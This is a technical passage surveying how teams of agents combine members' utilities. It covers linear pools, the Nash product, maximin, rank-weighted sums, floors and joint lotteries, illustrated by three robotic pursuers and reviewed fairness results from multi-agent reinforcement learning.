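When the targets are 1.5 apart, a linear pool with equal weights scores the midpoint above either target. When they are 4 apart, the midpoint gives each member only 0.135, and the pool scores either target higher. If the members toss a coin to choose between the targets, each can expect 0.50.

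The change happens at a distance of 2, and the curvature of the utilities explains why. The second derivative of uᵢ is

uᵢ″ = [(θ − θᵢ)² − 1] × uᵢ.

This is negative within one unit of the target, where the curve bends downwards, and positive further out, where it bends upwards. At the midpoint, each member is half the distance *D* from its target. If *D* is less than 2, both members' curves bend downwards there, and the midpoint is the highest point of the equal-weight pool. If *D* is more than 2, both curves bend upwards there, and the pool has a valley at the midpoint. When *D* is between 2 and about 2.2, the midpoint still scores higher than the targets themselves, but some points between the midpoint and a target score higher still.

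The same threshold holds for all other weights. As θ moves from A's target to B's, the pair of utilities traces the upper-right edge of the achievable set. That edge curves outwards at θ when the product of θ's distances to the two targets is at most 1. The product is largest at the midpoint, where it equals D²/4, so the edge curves outwards everywhere if D is at most 2. Every θ between the targets is then the best choice under some weights. When D is 4, a linear pool can select only points within about 0.001 of a target.

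Weerahandi and Zidek arrived at the number 2 with a different pool. In their estimation example, two people whose beliefs are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 choose the decision with the highest *Nash product*, the product of the members' gains. Among fixed estimates, the midpoint always has the highest product, even if the targets are 0 and 100. But if the members can also toss a coin to choose an estimate, the midpoint remains the best choice only while the targets are at most 2 apart.

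Beyond that, the members toss a fair coin to choose between two points, each slightly inside one member's target. When the targets are 2.5 apart, the points lie 0.15 inside them, and each member's expected utility is 0.526, compared with 0.458 at the midpoint. Weerahandi and Zidek compare the procedure to a significance test. If the two estimates are close enough to reflect similar knowledge, the members choose the midpoint, and otherwise they toss the coin.

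### More members and other utilities

For larger teams, de Waal, Groenewald and colleagues (1984), in *Multi-Bayesian Estimation Theory*, show that only the two most extreme targets matter if all members' utilities have the same *spread* (the width of the hill, earlier taken as one unit). At any point where a weighted sum of utilities levels off, the sum bends downwards if the weighted variance of the targets is less than the square of the spread. That variance is greatest when each extreme has half the weight. The edge is therefore free of dents if the extremes are at most two spreads apart, however many members have targets between them.

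This condition covers every possible choice of weights, so a particular compromise can be sound even if the condition fails. With targets at 0, 2 and 4, the extremes are too far apart to meet the condition, but an equal-weight pool still selects the middle target. De Waal and colleagues give a similar example for the Nash product. Two members want points about 1.8 units apart on a plane, and one is half as sensitive to error as the other. The achievable set is non-convex, but the team needs a coin toss only if the more sensitive member's weight in the product is between about 0.06 and 0.65. Outside that range, the best decision is a single point.

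The threshold also depends on the shape of the utilities. *Multi-Agent Predictors of an Exponential Interevent Time* (van Eeden and Zidek, 2005) studies agents that predict the wait until the next event and judge their errors in proportion to the true wait. For two such agents, the threshold applies to the ratio of their estimates rather than the difference. A compromise is safe if the larger estimate is at most about 5.8 times the smaller, or slightly more if the agents have little evidence. Estimates of 10 and 50 minutes pass this test because their ratio is 5.

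### The 1986 agreement test

Hager and Durrant-Whyte wanted a test that would work for different kinds of sensors, such as a camera and a touch probe that locate the same edge. They first convert the readings to a common frame of reference. For two readings z₁ and z₂ along a line, with spreads σ₁ and σ₂, their test is then

d² = (z₁ − z₂)² / [2(σ₁² + σ₂²)] ≤ 1.

The quantity *d* is a form of *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a gap relative to the uncertainty of the readings. In more than one dimension, matrices replace the squared spreads. If both spreads are 1, readings up to 2 apart pass the test, as they do in Weerahandi and Zidek's. Overstating the sensors' noise makes the test easier to pass, because larger spreads increase the gap allowed between readings.

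The derivation contains a sign error. It gives a sensor's utility a positive second derivative near the sensor's reading, where the utility actually curves downwards. The sign would be right for a loss, and the paper calls the same function both a utility and a loss within a few lines. The error does not affect the result, because a loss curves upwards exactly where the corresponding utility curves downwards.

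A later step does cause trouble. Hager and Durrant-Whyte first require that some estimate θ lie within one spread of both readings. They then require only that the average of the two squared distances, each measured in spreads, be at most 1. An estimate can meet this weaker requirement while lying well over one spread from one reading, if it is close enough to the other.

Suppose one sensor reads 0 with a spread of 1 and the other reads 4.2 with a spread of 3. The sensors pass the test because d² = 17.64/20, or about 0.88. The combined estimate is 0.42, which is 0.42 spreads from the first reading but 1.26 spreads from the second. No other estimate would meet the original requirement either, because it would have to lie both between −1 and 1 and between 1.2 and 7.2.

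Even the original requirement is too weak when the spreads differ. It ensures only that both utilities bend downwards at one place, so the edge can still have a dent elsewhere. De Waal and colleagues derived the exact condition. For spreads of 1 and 3, the readings can be at most about 2.53 apart, compared with 4 under the original requirement and 4.47 under the 1986 test. When the readings are 4.2 apart, an estimate of 2 gives the sensors utilities of about 0.14 and 0.76. A lottery that picks 0 with a probability of 13.5% and 4.2 otherwise keeps the first utility at about 0.14 and raises the second to about 0.92.

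For larger groups of equally precise sensors, the paper proposes an average over all pairs, which can hide a single bad reading. Suppose nine sensors with a spread of 1 read 0 and a tenth reads 4. The average is at most 0.36, below the limit of 1, although the tenth sensor fails the test against each of the others. The test is meant partly to help a team exclude faulty sensors, so designers should test each pair separately.

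Hager and Durrant-Whyte also draw too strong a conclusion from a failed test when they write that "there is no best decision and agreement cannot be reached". A linear pool still has a highest score. With the targets 4 apart and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best θ is almost exactly A's target. It scores 0.60 and leaves B with almost nothing. No worthwhile compromise exists here, but the pool returns an answer in the same form as when the members nearly agree. A separate test is therefore useful, even if the 1986 version needs correcting.

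They also state that an antagonistic team can agree without a lottery if the team utility is at least as high as every member's utility. A linear pool with positive weights is a weighted average, so it can't meet this condition unless all the members' utilities are equal.

### Filling the dent with a joint lottery

In a *joint lottery*, the team chooses at random among joint decisions, and all members follow the same result. If decision *x* has probability *p* and decision *y* has the rest, each member's expected utility is

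p × uᵢ(x) + (1 − p) × uᵢ(y).

On the drawing, this point lies on the straight line between *x* and *y*. By varying *p*, the team can reach every point on the line, and by mixing more decisions it can fill every dent. The set of expected utilities is therefore always convex. In White's example, an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) gives (1.5, 1.5), which both members prefer to (1, 1).

The three pursuers can do the same by drawing lots for who leads the close chase. Each then has a one-third chance of 0 and a two-thirds chance of 10, for an expected utility of 6.67, compared with 6 from the detour. Once the team allows lotteries, the detour is no longer Pareto-optimal, although one pursuer will still end up with 0.

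This comparison assumes the points measure how the pursuers value risks. If each pursuer's utility is instead the square root of its points, the lottery is worth about 2.11 to each pursuer and the detour about 2.45, so the detour no longer lies in a dent. A designer can't tell whether the set has a dent until the utilities reflect the members' attitudes to risk.

A team that uses a linear pool doesn't need to consider joint lotteries, because a lottery's score is never higher than that of its best possible result. Hager and Durrant-Whyte, however, write that an altruistic team must consider them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves that lotteries are unnecessary for sequential decisions when the members share one reward and can remember everything that has happened. The proof works backwards from the last step to show that the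 team can always put all the probability on one best joint action.

The result also holds when members have private information. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) notes that some plan without randomness always minimizes a single expected cost, but finding that plan is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in every case.

Lotteries become useful when the team must also respect limits. Suppose the designer wants the highest total for the pursuers but requires an expected utility of at least 6 for each. Every fixed chase leaves at least one pursuer below 6, so the best fixed plan is the detour, with a total of 18. Drawing lots for the lead meets the requirement and raises the total to 20.

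Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, study teams that minimise one long-term objective while keeping others within limits. They note that such teams generally need joint randomisation for *strong Lagrangian duality*, which lets a planner replace each limit with a penalty for breaking it and still get the right optimum. For the pursuers, adding penalties only changes the weights of a linear pool, and no choice of weights leads them to pick the detour. The penalty method therefore gives 20 as the best total, which is correct only if the team can draw lots rather than follow a fixed plan.

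### Why the members need the same coin

Agents that randomize independently don't produce a joint lottery. If each of three pursuers independently takes the lead with probability one third, exactly one leads in only 44% of cases. Nobody leads in 30%, and at least two drive into the gap in front in 26%. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) therefore treats the results a team can produce with private randomness separately from those that it can produce with a common random source.

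The same problem arises when agents learn from recordings of successful teams. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, train a central model on recorded joint actions and then train separate agents to reproduce its behaviour. In their simplest hard case, two agents must take opposite actions, and either arrangement works. The central model can pick one arrangement at random, but an agent that can't observe the pick learns an average of the two actions, which may be useless.

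Better training of the central model doesn't remove this limit, because agents that randomise independently can't reliably take opposite actions while still using both arrangements. Lee and colleagues therefore also test a version in which all agents receive a shared random signal that determines which arrangement they follow. Each agent still works out its own action from what it observes and doesn't have to exchange observations or actions with the others.

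The executive could draw the lot and announce the result to the pursuers. If radio contact is unreliable, the designer could instead load the same list of random numbers into every pursuer before the mission, as long as the pursuers also agree on which number applies to which chase.

### Decisions in sequence

Most teams make many decisions in a row, so they need a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a *stochastic* policy may choose at random. How much a designer can achieve with linear weights depends on whether the team allows stochastic policies.

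In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when stochastic policies are allowed, the achievable set is convex, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then best under some set of positive weights. If only deterministic policies are allowed, some Pareto-optimal policies may not be best under any weights, as with the detour.

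Even with stochastic policies, the weights may not single out the policy the designer wants. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of them is Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, every mixture scores 0.5, and with any other weights, one of the two pure actions scores highest. A designer who wants an even mixture must specify it in some other way, because a planner using equal weights may return either pure action.

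The result does simplify the search for a list of plans to show a user. Roijers and colleagues point out that a convex coverage set is enough if the user's utility is linear or the user accepts lotteries, because mixtures of plans in the set can match or beat any plan left out. For the pursuers, this set leaves out the detour. The designer needs the full list of Pareto-optimal plans only if the user's utility may be nonlinear and the plan must be deterministic.

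The amount of randomness can be small. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, consider a single controller with several objectives, each measured by its long-run average. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and that the long-run averages under any fixed policy don't depend on where the system starts. The corners of the achievable set are then deterministic policies, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one situation. The controller can therefore reach any point on the edge between them by randomising only in that situation. With *K* objectives and any team utility that rises with each of them, a mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies is enough.

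Averaging the results of two policies equally can require choosing between them with unequal probabilities. Suppose two policies differ only in which way a robot turns at a junction, and the robot is at the junction 20% of the time under the first policy and 60% under the second. To get the average of their results, the robot should follow the first policy on only 25% of its visits. It takes three times as long to return after following the first policy as after following the second, so each policy takes up half of its time.

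Team members may also hold private information, and then they must coordinate their random choices. Khan and Subramanian compare two ways to do this. The members can use a shared coin to draw one complete plan at the start, or a coordinator who knows only what all members know can randomise at each step. The coordinator gives each member a rule for acting on its own private information. They prove that both methods can produce the same long-term results if the number of possible observations is finite, so a designer can then choose whichever is easier to build.

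### Alternatives to tossing a coin

People may object to a lottery even when it improves everyone's prospects. Roijers and colleagues say that tossing a coin may be inappropriate in medical treatment, and van Eeden and Zidek call the need for randomised rules "practically objectionable".

If the decision recurs, the members can take turns instead. In White's example, an agent that alternates between (3, 0) and (0, 3) does better on both objectives than one that always takes (1, 1), unless it discounts future rewards heavily. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before it, alternating is worth about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other, while always taking (1, 1) is worth 10 on each. Pursuers could also take turns in front if the owner could repair any damage to the leader before the next chase. They can't if the leader is destroyed, because it can't take part in later chases.

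Where members disagree about facts, they can collect more evidence. Weerahandi and Zidek discuss two people who must act on one of two hypotheses and who both want only to be right. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is open, and both people count equally. Under the Nash product, they should act as if the bridge is open, without a lottery, when the average of their odds against its being open is at most 1. If one thinks it 90% likely to be open and the other 40%, the average is about 0.8, so they need no lottery. If they think it 90% and 10% likely, the average is about 4.6 for both hypotheses, so they do need one. Weerahandi and Zidek suggest that a team that dislikes lotteries could keep collecting data until one of the averages falls to 1, though they did not study how well this rule performs.

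Van Eeden and Zidek study a prediction problem in which two agents see the same data but start from different prior beliefs. They show that the probability that the agents can agree without a lottery approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. If the prior beliefs are close enough, agreement is certain before the agents see any data. But evidence can't resolve a conflict of objectives. Even if the three pursuers agreed on every fact about the gap and the evader, each would still score higher with a teammate in front.

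## Pools that protect the worst-off member

No set of weights makes a linear pool choose the pursuers' detour, because large enough gains for the teammates always outweigh the leader's destruction. A designer who wants the detour has to change the formula. The main candidates are the Nash product, the maximin rule, rank-weighted sums, and a linear pool with a minimum utility for each member.

### The Nash product

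The Nash product multiplies the members' gains over the disagreement point:

N = (u₁ − c₁) × (u₂ − c₂) × … × (uₙ − cₙ)

Here cᵢ is member *i*'s utility at that point. The formula applies only to plans that leave no member below its cᵢ, so each member has a veto. Without this restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive number. The pursuers get 4 each by hunting alone, so the detour scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The leader vetoes the close chase because it would get less than 4.

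John Nash derived the formula in 1950 from conditions on how a group should choose. As Weerahandi and Zidek present them, the choice must be achievable, and no other decision may be better for every member. Three further conditions are more open to dispute:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one member's gains by a positive number doesn't change the decision.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the members leaves the achievable set unchanged, they all gain equally.
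- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the team wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the decision.

If the team can use joint lotteries, maximising the Nash product is the only rule that meets all five conditions. A team that can't use lotteries can still maximise the product, but this justification doesn't apply.

The Nash product's main practical advantage is scale invariance. Tripling A's points made the linear pool switch from the chase to the detour, but it triples the Nash product of every plan and so leaves their ranking unchanged, provided the designer also triples A's disagreement utility. The designer needs to know each member's utilities and disagreement point, but not an exchange rate between members' utilities. This suits agents that work for different people.

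The drawback is that the product does not use such a rate even when one is available. In the example of the 100 chips, worth $1 each to one person and $99 each to the other, maximizing the product gives each person 50 chips, so one receives $50 and the other $4,950.

The product doesn't always favour the worst-off member either. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) compares two results for a pair of agents, (10, 1) and (3, 3). With gains counted from zero, the products are 10 and 9, so the product favours the unequal result. But if each agent could get 1 without an agreement, gains would be counted from 1, and the products would be 0 and 4, favouring the equal result.

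The disagreement point also gives an advantage to members with good alternatives. Suppose the pursuers can draw lots for the lead with any probabilities they like, and choose the probabilities that maximize the Nash product. If all three would get 4 alone, each leads a third of the time. If A would get 5.5 alone, A leads only 23% of the time, and B and C lead 38% each.

Designers can also give the members unequal exponents that add up to one. Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that dropping the symmetry condition leaves only rules of this form. The exponents equal the shares the members would choose if they divided one unit of utility among themselves. Weerahandi and Zidek suggest that a member who doubts its own judgement could accept a smaller exponent, though they note that nobody has settled exactly how to choose the exponents.

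The Nash product can also make a member worse off when a new option becomes available. Suppose two robots get nothing if they disagree, and can choose between plans worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), or draw lots among them. The Nash product selects (7.5, 7.5). If a plan worth (10, 7) becomes available, the Nash product selects it, and the second robot's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* avoids this by giving each member the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here it mixes the new plan with (0, 10), giving each robot an expected payoff of about 7.7. However, it doesn't satisfy the independence condition.

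Another alternative, the *proportional solution*, can give everyone equal gains, which would mean dividing the chips 99 to 1. It is not scale invariant, so everyone's gains must be measured on a common scale.

### Maximin and rank-weighted sums

The maximin rule scores a plan by its lowest member utility:

M = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The detour scores 6, hunting alone 4 and the chase 0. The rule needs no weights, but all utilities need a common scale and a common zero so that the designer can tell which member is worst off. The rule gives that member absolute priority, so it ranks (6.1, 6.1, 6.1) above (6, 50, 50) and ties (4, 4, 4) with (4, 10, 10). This tie violates the unanimity condition of 1986. A common fix, *lexicographic maximin*, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on.

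With rescaled utilities, maximin can select any Pareto-optimal plan that gives everyone a positive utility, including plans that no linear pool can select. To select such a plan, the designer divides each member's utility by what that member gets from it. The plan then scores 1, and any plan that gives members different utilities scores less because it leaves someone worse off.

A rank-weighted sum, also called a *generalised Gini* function, is less extreme. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

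R = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0 and the weights add up to 1

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, whichever member it belongs to. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) lists three properties of this formula. The score rises when any member gains. It also rises when utility moves from a better-off member to a worse-off one, if the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. It stays the same when members swap utilities.

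With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chase scores 5 and the detour 6. More generally, the detour wins whenever the first weight is above 0.4. A linear pool would need all three weights above 0.4, which is impossible because they sum to 1. Here one is enough because it always goes to whoever is worst off. The drawback is that the designer needs a common scale and must defend the choice of weights.

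Siddique and colleagues state that the best policy under such a formula is always in the convex coverage set. That is true only if the team can choose among plans at random. The detour scores highest among the pursuers' fixed plans, but it isn't in the set.

### One setting from the sum to maximin

Engineers who divide bandwidth among network users have a formula that includes several of these rules. It adds up a transformed version of each member's utility:

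Uₐ(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

At α = 0 this is the plain sum. At α = 1 it ranks plans the same way as the Nash product with gains measured from zero, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. *FairDICE* (2025) uses this family of functions to balance the objectives of a single agent.

For the pursuers, the detour scores higher than the chase once α exceeds about 0.21, so even mild concern for the worst-off member is enough to favor it. Only α = 1 removes the need for a common scale, because at any other finite setting, changing one member's unit changes that member's influence.

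### Floors

A designer can also keep the linear pool and restrict the plans it may choose from:

maximise Σ λᵢuᵢ, subject to uᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every member *i*

The floor fᵢ is the least that member *i* must receive. The designer can set it in the member's own units, for example as a maximum chance of destruction, but still needs a common scale to add up the members' objectives. With floors of 4, the team can't choose a close chase, and the detour scores highest of the remaining plans.

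Floors are easy to explain and audit, but they offer no protection above the set level. If two plans both meet a floor of 4, the team still chooses between them by the linear pool, even if one leaves a pursuer at exactly 4 and the other spreads the gains evenly. Floors are also rigid, since a plan that gives one pursuer 3.9 is unacceptable no matter how much it gives the others.

### The pursuers' choices

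The table compares the detour with the chase and with a chase whose leader is chosen by lot. The linear pools use equal weights. The table omits hunting alone because it never ranks first.

| Team utility | Detour | Close chase | Lots, by expected utilities | Choice without lots | Choice with lots, by expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Chase | Chase or lots |
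| Nash product, gains over 4 | 8 | Veto | 19 | Detour | Lots |
| Nash product, gains over 0 | 216 | 0 | 296 | Detour | Lots |
| Maximin | 6 | 0 | 6.67 | Detour | Lots |
| Rank weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 6.67 | Detour | Lots |
| Linear pool, floors of 4 | 6 | Below floor | 6.67 | Detour | Lots |

All the protective formulas pick the detour among the fixed plans, so this example gives a designer little reason to prefer one formula over another. If the team scores a lottery by expected utilities, they all switch to drawing lots, even though one pursuer will then be destroyed.

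### Expected utilities or realised outcomes

The team can score a lottery by applying the formula to each member's expected utility, as in the table, or by applying it to each possible result and averaging the scores. Every result of drawing lots is a close chase, so the second method gives drawing lots the same score as the chase.

With gains counted from zero, the Nash product of the expected utilities from drawing lots is 6.67³, or about 296, which is higher than the detour's 216. If the product is calculated on realised outcomes instead, drawing lots scores 0 and the detour ranks higher. The choice between expected utilities and realised outcomes therefore matters as much as the choice of formula. Only a linear pool without floors gives the same answer both ways.

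Researchers in multi-objective learning call the two methods *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*. In Rădulescu and colleagues' commuting example, the first suits commuters who judge the month's average, and the second suits commuters who judge every trip.

Harsanyi's theorem explains why both methods have a drawback. If the team applies a protective formula to expected utilities, it may prefer drawing lots to every chase the lots could select. Diamond defended that preference, but an expected-utility maximiser can't have it. If the team applies the formula to realised outcomes, it does maximise an expected score, but it overrules all three pursuers, each of whom prefers an expected 6.67 to a certain 6.

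Using expected utilities also requires the executive to stick to its plan after the lot is drawn, as with Diamond's coin toss. If the executive scores the plans again once A has been drawn, A's expected utility will be 0, so it will call off the chase and take the detour.

Weerahandi and Zidek write the Nash product with an exponent of 1/*n* on each gain and note that leaving it out gives the same solution. This is true for expected utilities but not for realised outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives all three pursuers 8 or all three 1, with equal chances. Without the exponent, the gamble's average product is 256.5, higher than the detour's 216, although each pursuer expects only 4.5 from the gamble and 6 from the detour. With the exponent of 1/3, the gamble scores 4.5 and the detour 6.

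The designer must also decide what period an outcome covers. If the owner can repair the leader after each chase, and a different pursuer leads each of three chases, every pursuer gets a total of 20, compared with 18 from three detours. Taking turns therefore scores higher over the three chases, even though the detour scores higher in any single chase. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) describes earlier work that uses expected scalarised returns to make agents' results fair both within and across time steps.

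Siddique and colleagues give an example in which counting past rewards changes the best action. One user has already received 10 points and another none. The next action can give 10 points to the second user or 5 to each. The worse-off user's reward has a weight of 0.8 and the other's has a weight of 0.2. If only future rewards count, the even split scores 5 and giving all 10 points to the second user scores 2. If past rewards also count, the even split scores 7 and giving all 10 points to the second user scores 10.

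Published definitions often use expected returns. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* uses them for the Nash product, and *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them for the minimum, the generalised Gini function and the product. Under these definitions, drawing lots to decide which agent is destroyed counts as fair. That may be acceptable when the agents have separate owners who agreed to the draw in advance. A designer who wants to avoid the destruction should score realised outcomes instead.

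### Results from training and program search

The examples so far suggest that protecting the worst-off member lowers the total. Experiments show that the loss can be almost nothing or quite large.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used a game called Cleanup, in which ten agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. One language model wrote a program to control all ten agents, while another repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools. The second model kept a revision only if it raised the chosen objective, either the total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. The table gives averages over two runs of each combination of program writer and objective.

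| Program writer | Objective | Total reward per step | Worst-off agent's reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

With Gemini, the maximin objective reduced the total by about 1%. Over a 1,000-step episode, the average agent earned 316 and the worst-off agent earned slightly less. With Sonnet, the total fell by 18%, which Gallego attributes to that model having more difficulty writing complex coordination rules.

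The programs written to maximise the total made some agents clean permanently. In three of the four maximin runs, the agents took turns, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and collecting together. Gallego averages each agent's reward over the test episodes before taking the minimum, so the score uses expected utilities. A program that picked agents at random in each episode to clean throughout it could therefore have scored well, but taking turns within an episode also protects the agents' realised outcomes.

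In another game, Gathering, no agent has to do work that earns it no reward, and maximising the total already gave four agents nearly equal rewards. A fairness objective therefore seems most useful when a task includes a job that benefits everyone but doesn't reward the agent doing it. The evidence is limited to two simple grid games, and one program controlled every agent, so none could refuse its turn at such a job.

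Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three agents to reach three separate goals while avoiding obstacles. In the efficient version, rewards guided agents towards the assignment of goals with the shortest total distance. In the fair version, rewards guided them towards the assignment that minimised the longest distance, with a bonus for keeping the distances travelled even. The agents then had to choose goals from what they could observe locally. In tests with 3, 5 and 10 agents, those trained on the fair version scored about 21% higher on fairness and travelled about 7% further in total than those trained on the efficient version.

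Aloor and colleagues measure fairness as the average distance the agents travel divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio can rise because agents with short routes take longer ones, so the 21% increase doesn't show that the agent with the longest route travelled less.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single controller for the traffic lights at a junction. Each of the four roads into the junction had its own score, which fell as its cars waited longer. Training on the average score left the worst-off road at −2,397, while training on the lowest expected score raised this to −1,455. The method searches for weights in a linear pool, and it gave 73% of the weight to the two busiest roads.

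A third controller, trained on the expected value of the lowest score, reached −1,837. It did even worse in a maze with one item of one type and three of another. There it collected an average of 0.64 items of the first type and 0.60 of the second, while the new method collected 0.96 and 2.88. Park, Byeon and colleagues explain that the third controller's learning signal stays at zero until the agent has found both types. The comparison favours their method, because they judge all controllers by the lowest expected score. But it shows that an objective based on realised outcomes can be harder to learn.

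A fairness objective may also raise the team's total reward. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) reports that agents trained on a Nash-type objective were more efficient overall than agents trained on the sum. The suggested reason is that an agent trained on the sum gets credit for rewards it did nothing to produce, which can trap the team in poor, specialised roles. If so, the gain comes from easier learning, since a team that maximised the sum perfectly would have the highest total by definition.

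### When a formula breaks down

The Nash product fails when one member can't gain. Suppose C is too far away to take part and gets 4 whatever happens. C's gain is then zero under every plan, which makes every product zero, so a detour that helps A and B ties with hunting alone. The usual fix is to leave C out of the product but still require that C get at least 4.

Another fix is to add a small positive constant to every member's utility, as *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) does to keep its formula defined near zero. But the constant weakens the protection for the worst-off member. With gains counted from zero, adding more than about 12.6 to each pursuer's utility makes the Nash product higher for the chase than for the detour.

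Maximin can impose large losses on other members for a small gain to the worst-off one. Suppose C has a failing motor and gets 1 from most plans, but 1.1 from a plan that cuts A and B from 10 to 5 each. Maximin chooses that plan, and so does lexicographic maximin, which differs only in how it breaks ties. With rank weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst-off to best-off, the plan is rejected because C's gain adds 0.05 to the score while A's and B's losses subtract 2.5. Adding a small share of the average to the minimum has a similar effect.

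The same problem can disrupt learning. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and found that settings above 1 could make training unstable. At those settings, agents that do well have almost no influence on the objective, so the updates depend on the worst learner and become erratic if that agent stops exploring. Limiting the size of each update partly solves the problem.

Floors can rule out every plan. If each pursuer must get at least 7, the team needs a total of 21, but even drawing lots gives only 20. Floors at the disagreement point avoid this as long as the members can still act alone. If higher floors rule out every plan, the designer can lower them all by the same amount until some plan qualifies. This is the same as applying maximin to each member's utility minus its floor. For the pursuers, floors of 6 allow the detour, and floors of 6.67 allow drawing lots if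 only expected utilities must meet them.

The designer can also charge a penalty for each point below a floor. With floors of 4, the chase totals 20 minus four times the penalty, so the detour scores higher if the penalty is above 0.5. This works where the penalties in the previous section's constrained problem failed, because those also gave credit for utility above the floor and so only changed the weights. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) instead enforces fairness as a constraint during training, to avoid tuning penalties by hand. An advantage of a penalty is that it sets how much the rest of the team must gain before it may push a member below its floor.

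## Checking global control for members sacrificed to the team

A floor or a penalty protects a member only from losses that the designer has included in that member's utility. Under global control, a missing loss may go unnoticed until robots fail to return, and even then the cause isn't obvious. The team utility may have left out the member's loss. It may have included the loss, but the others' gains were larger, which can be a good reason to accept the loss. Or each loss may be acceptable by itself, but the same member bears it every time. In all three cases the team scores well while one member ends up with little or nothing, so the designer has to test for each cause separately.

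### Testing for the three causes

To find a loss that the team utility omits, the designer subtracts a penalty for each lost member and solves the problem again. Suppose the pursuers score points only for catching evaders, so the utility leaves out the cost of replacing a pursuer. If that cost is equivalent to *c* points, every close chase is worth 20 − *c* in total. The detour loses no pursuers and is still worth 18, so the team switches to it once *c* exceeds 2. The designer therefore only needs to know whether *c* is above or below 2.

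If the executive compares averages instead of totals, the charge should be *c*/3. If a pursuer's utility already reflects its destruction, the charge should cover only what that utility leaves out. The break-even point also depends on the risk that the leader is destroyed. If the leader survived half of the close chases and then earned 10 like its teammates, a chase would be worth 25 − *c*/2 on average, and the team would take the detour only if *c* were above 14.

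A simulation that stops at the capture leaves out everything the lost pursuer would have done afterwards. If the pursuer misses just one later detour worth 6 points to it, and its teammates earn no more in its absence, that loss alone puts *c* above 2. This kind of omission may explain why Hager and Durrant-Whyte lost pursuers under the linear pool.

To check that the gains outweigh a loss, the designer can try every charge that a reasonable owner might defend. If the estimates run from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the chase scores higher at every charge. If they run from 1 to 5, the choice depends on the charge, so the designer needs a better estimate. The designer can also state how much the team gives up to avoid the loss, because an owner can judge that trade more easily than a set of weights. Here, before any charge, the team gives up 2 of its 20 points, or 10%, to save the leader.

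Neither test can detect that the same member is always sacrificed, because every close chase has the same total whoever leads it. To detect this, the designer must log who bears the losses over many runs. If the lead were assigned at random among the three pursuers, the chance of the same one leading five chases in a row would be 1 in 81, so such a streak suggests a fixed cause, such as the executive's tie-break. The log should record whatever members give up, which may be something other than survival. For example, Aloor and colleagues track the distance each agent travels, and *AdaFair-MARL* balances workloads.

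Once the log shows a pattern, the designer can swap A's starting position with another member's and run the plan again. If the loss moves with the position, it depends on circumstances, such as which member is nearest to the gap, but if it stays with A, it depends on A's identity. If the cause is only a tie-break between identical robots, the team can rotate the role without any drawback. In teams that learn their roles, rotation may have drawbacks.

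### Shared reward and the designated captor

Grupen, Selman and Lee showed in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2022) that such roles can develop without anyone designing them. They trained three simulated pursuers to catch one evader that steered away from them by a fixed rule. As in the 1986 game, the robots controlled only their headings. The reward was 50 points for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one.

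The evader's speed stayed at 1.0 while the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training games. Grupen and colleagues treat speed as a measure of skill because a pursuer that is faster than the evader can catch it alone, while slower pursuers have to work together. Each pursuer learned separately. With individual reward, only the pursuer that made the capture earned points, while with shared reward, each pursuer received the sum of the team's rewards.

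Pursuers with individual reward began to fail at a speed of 1.0, where chasing in a straight line stops working. They never learned to coordinate better than pursuers that head straight for the evader. Pursuers with shared reward kept catching the evader down to a speed of 0.5.

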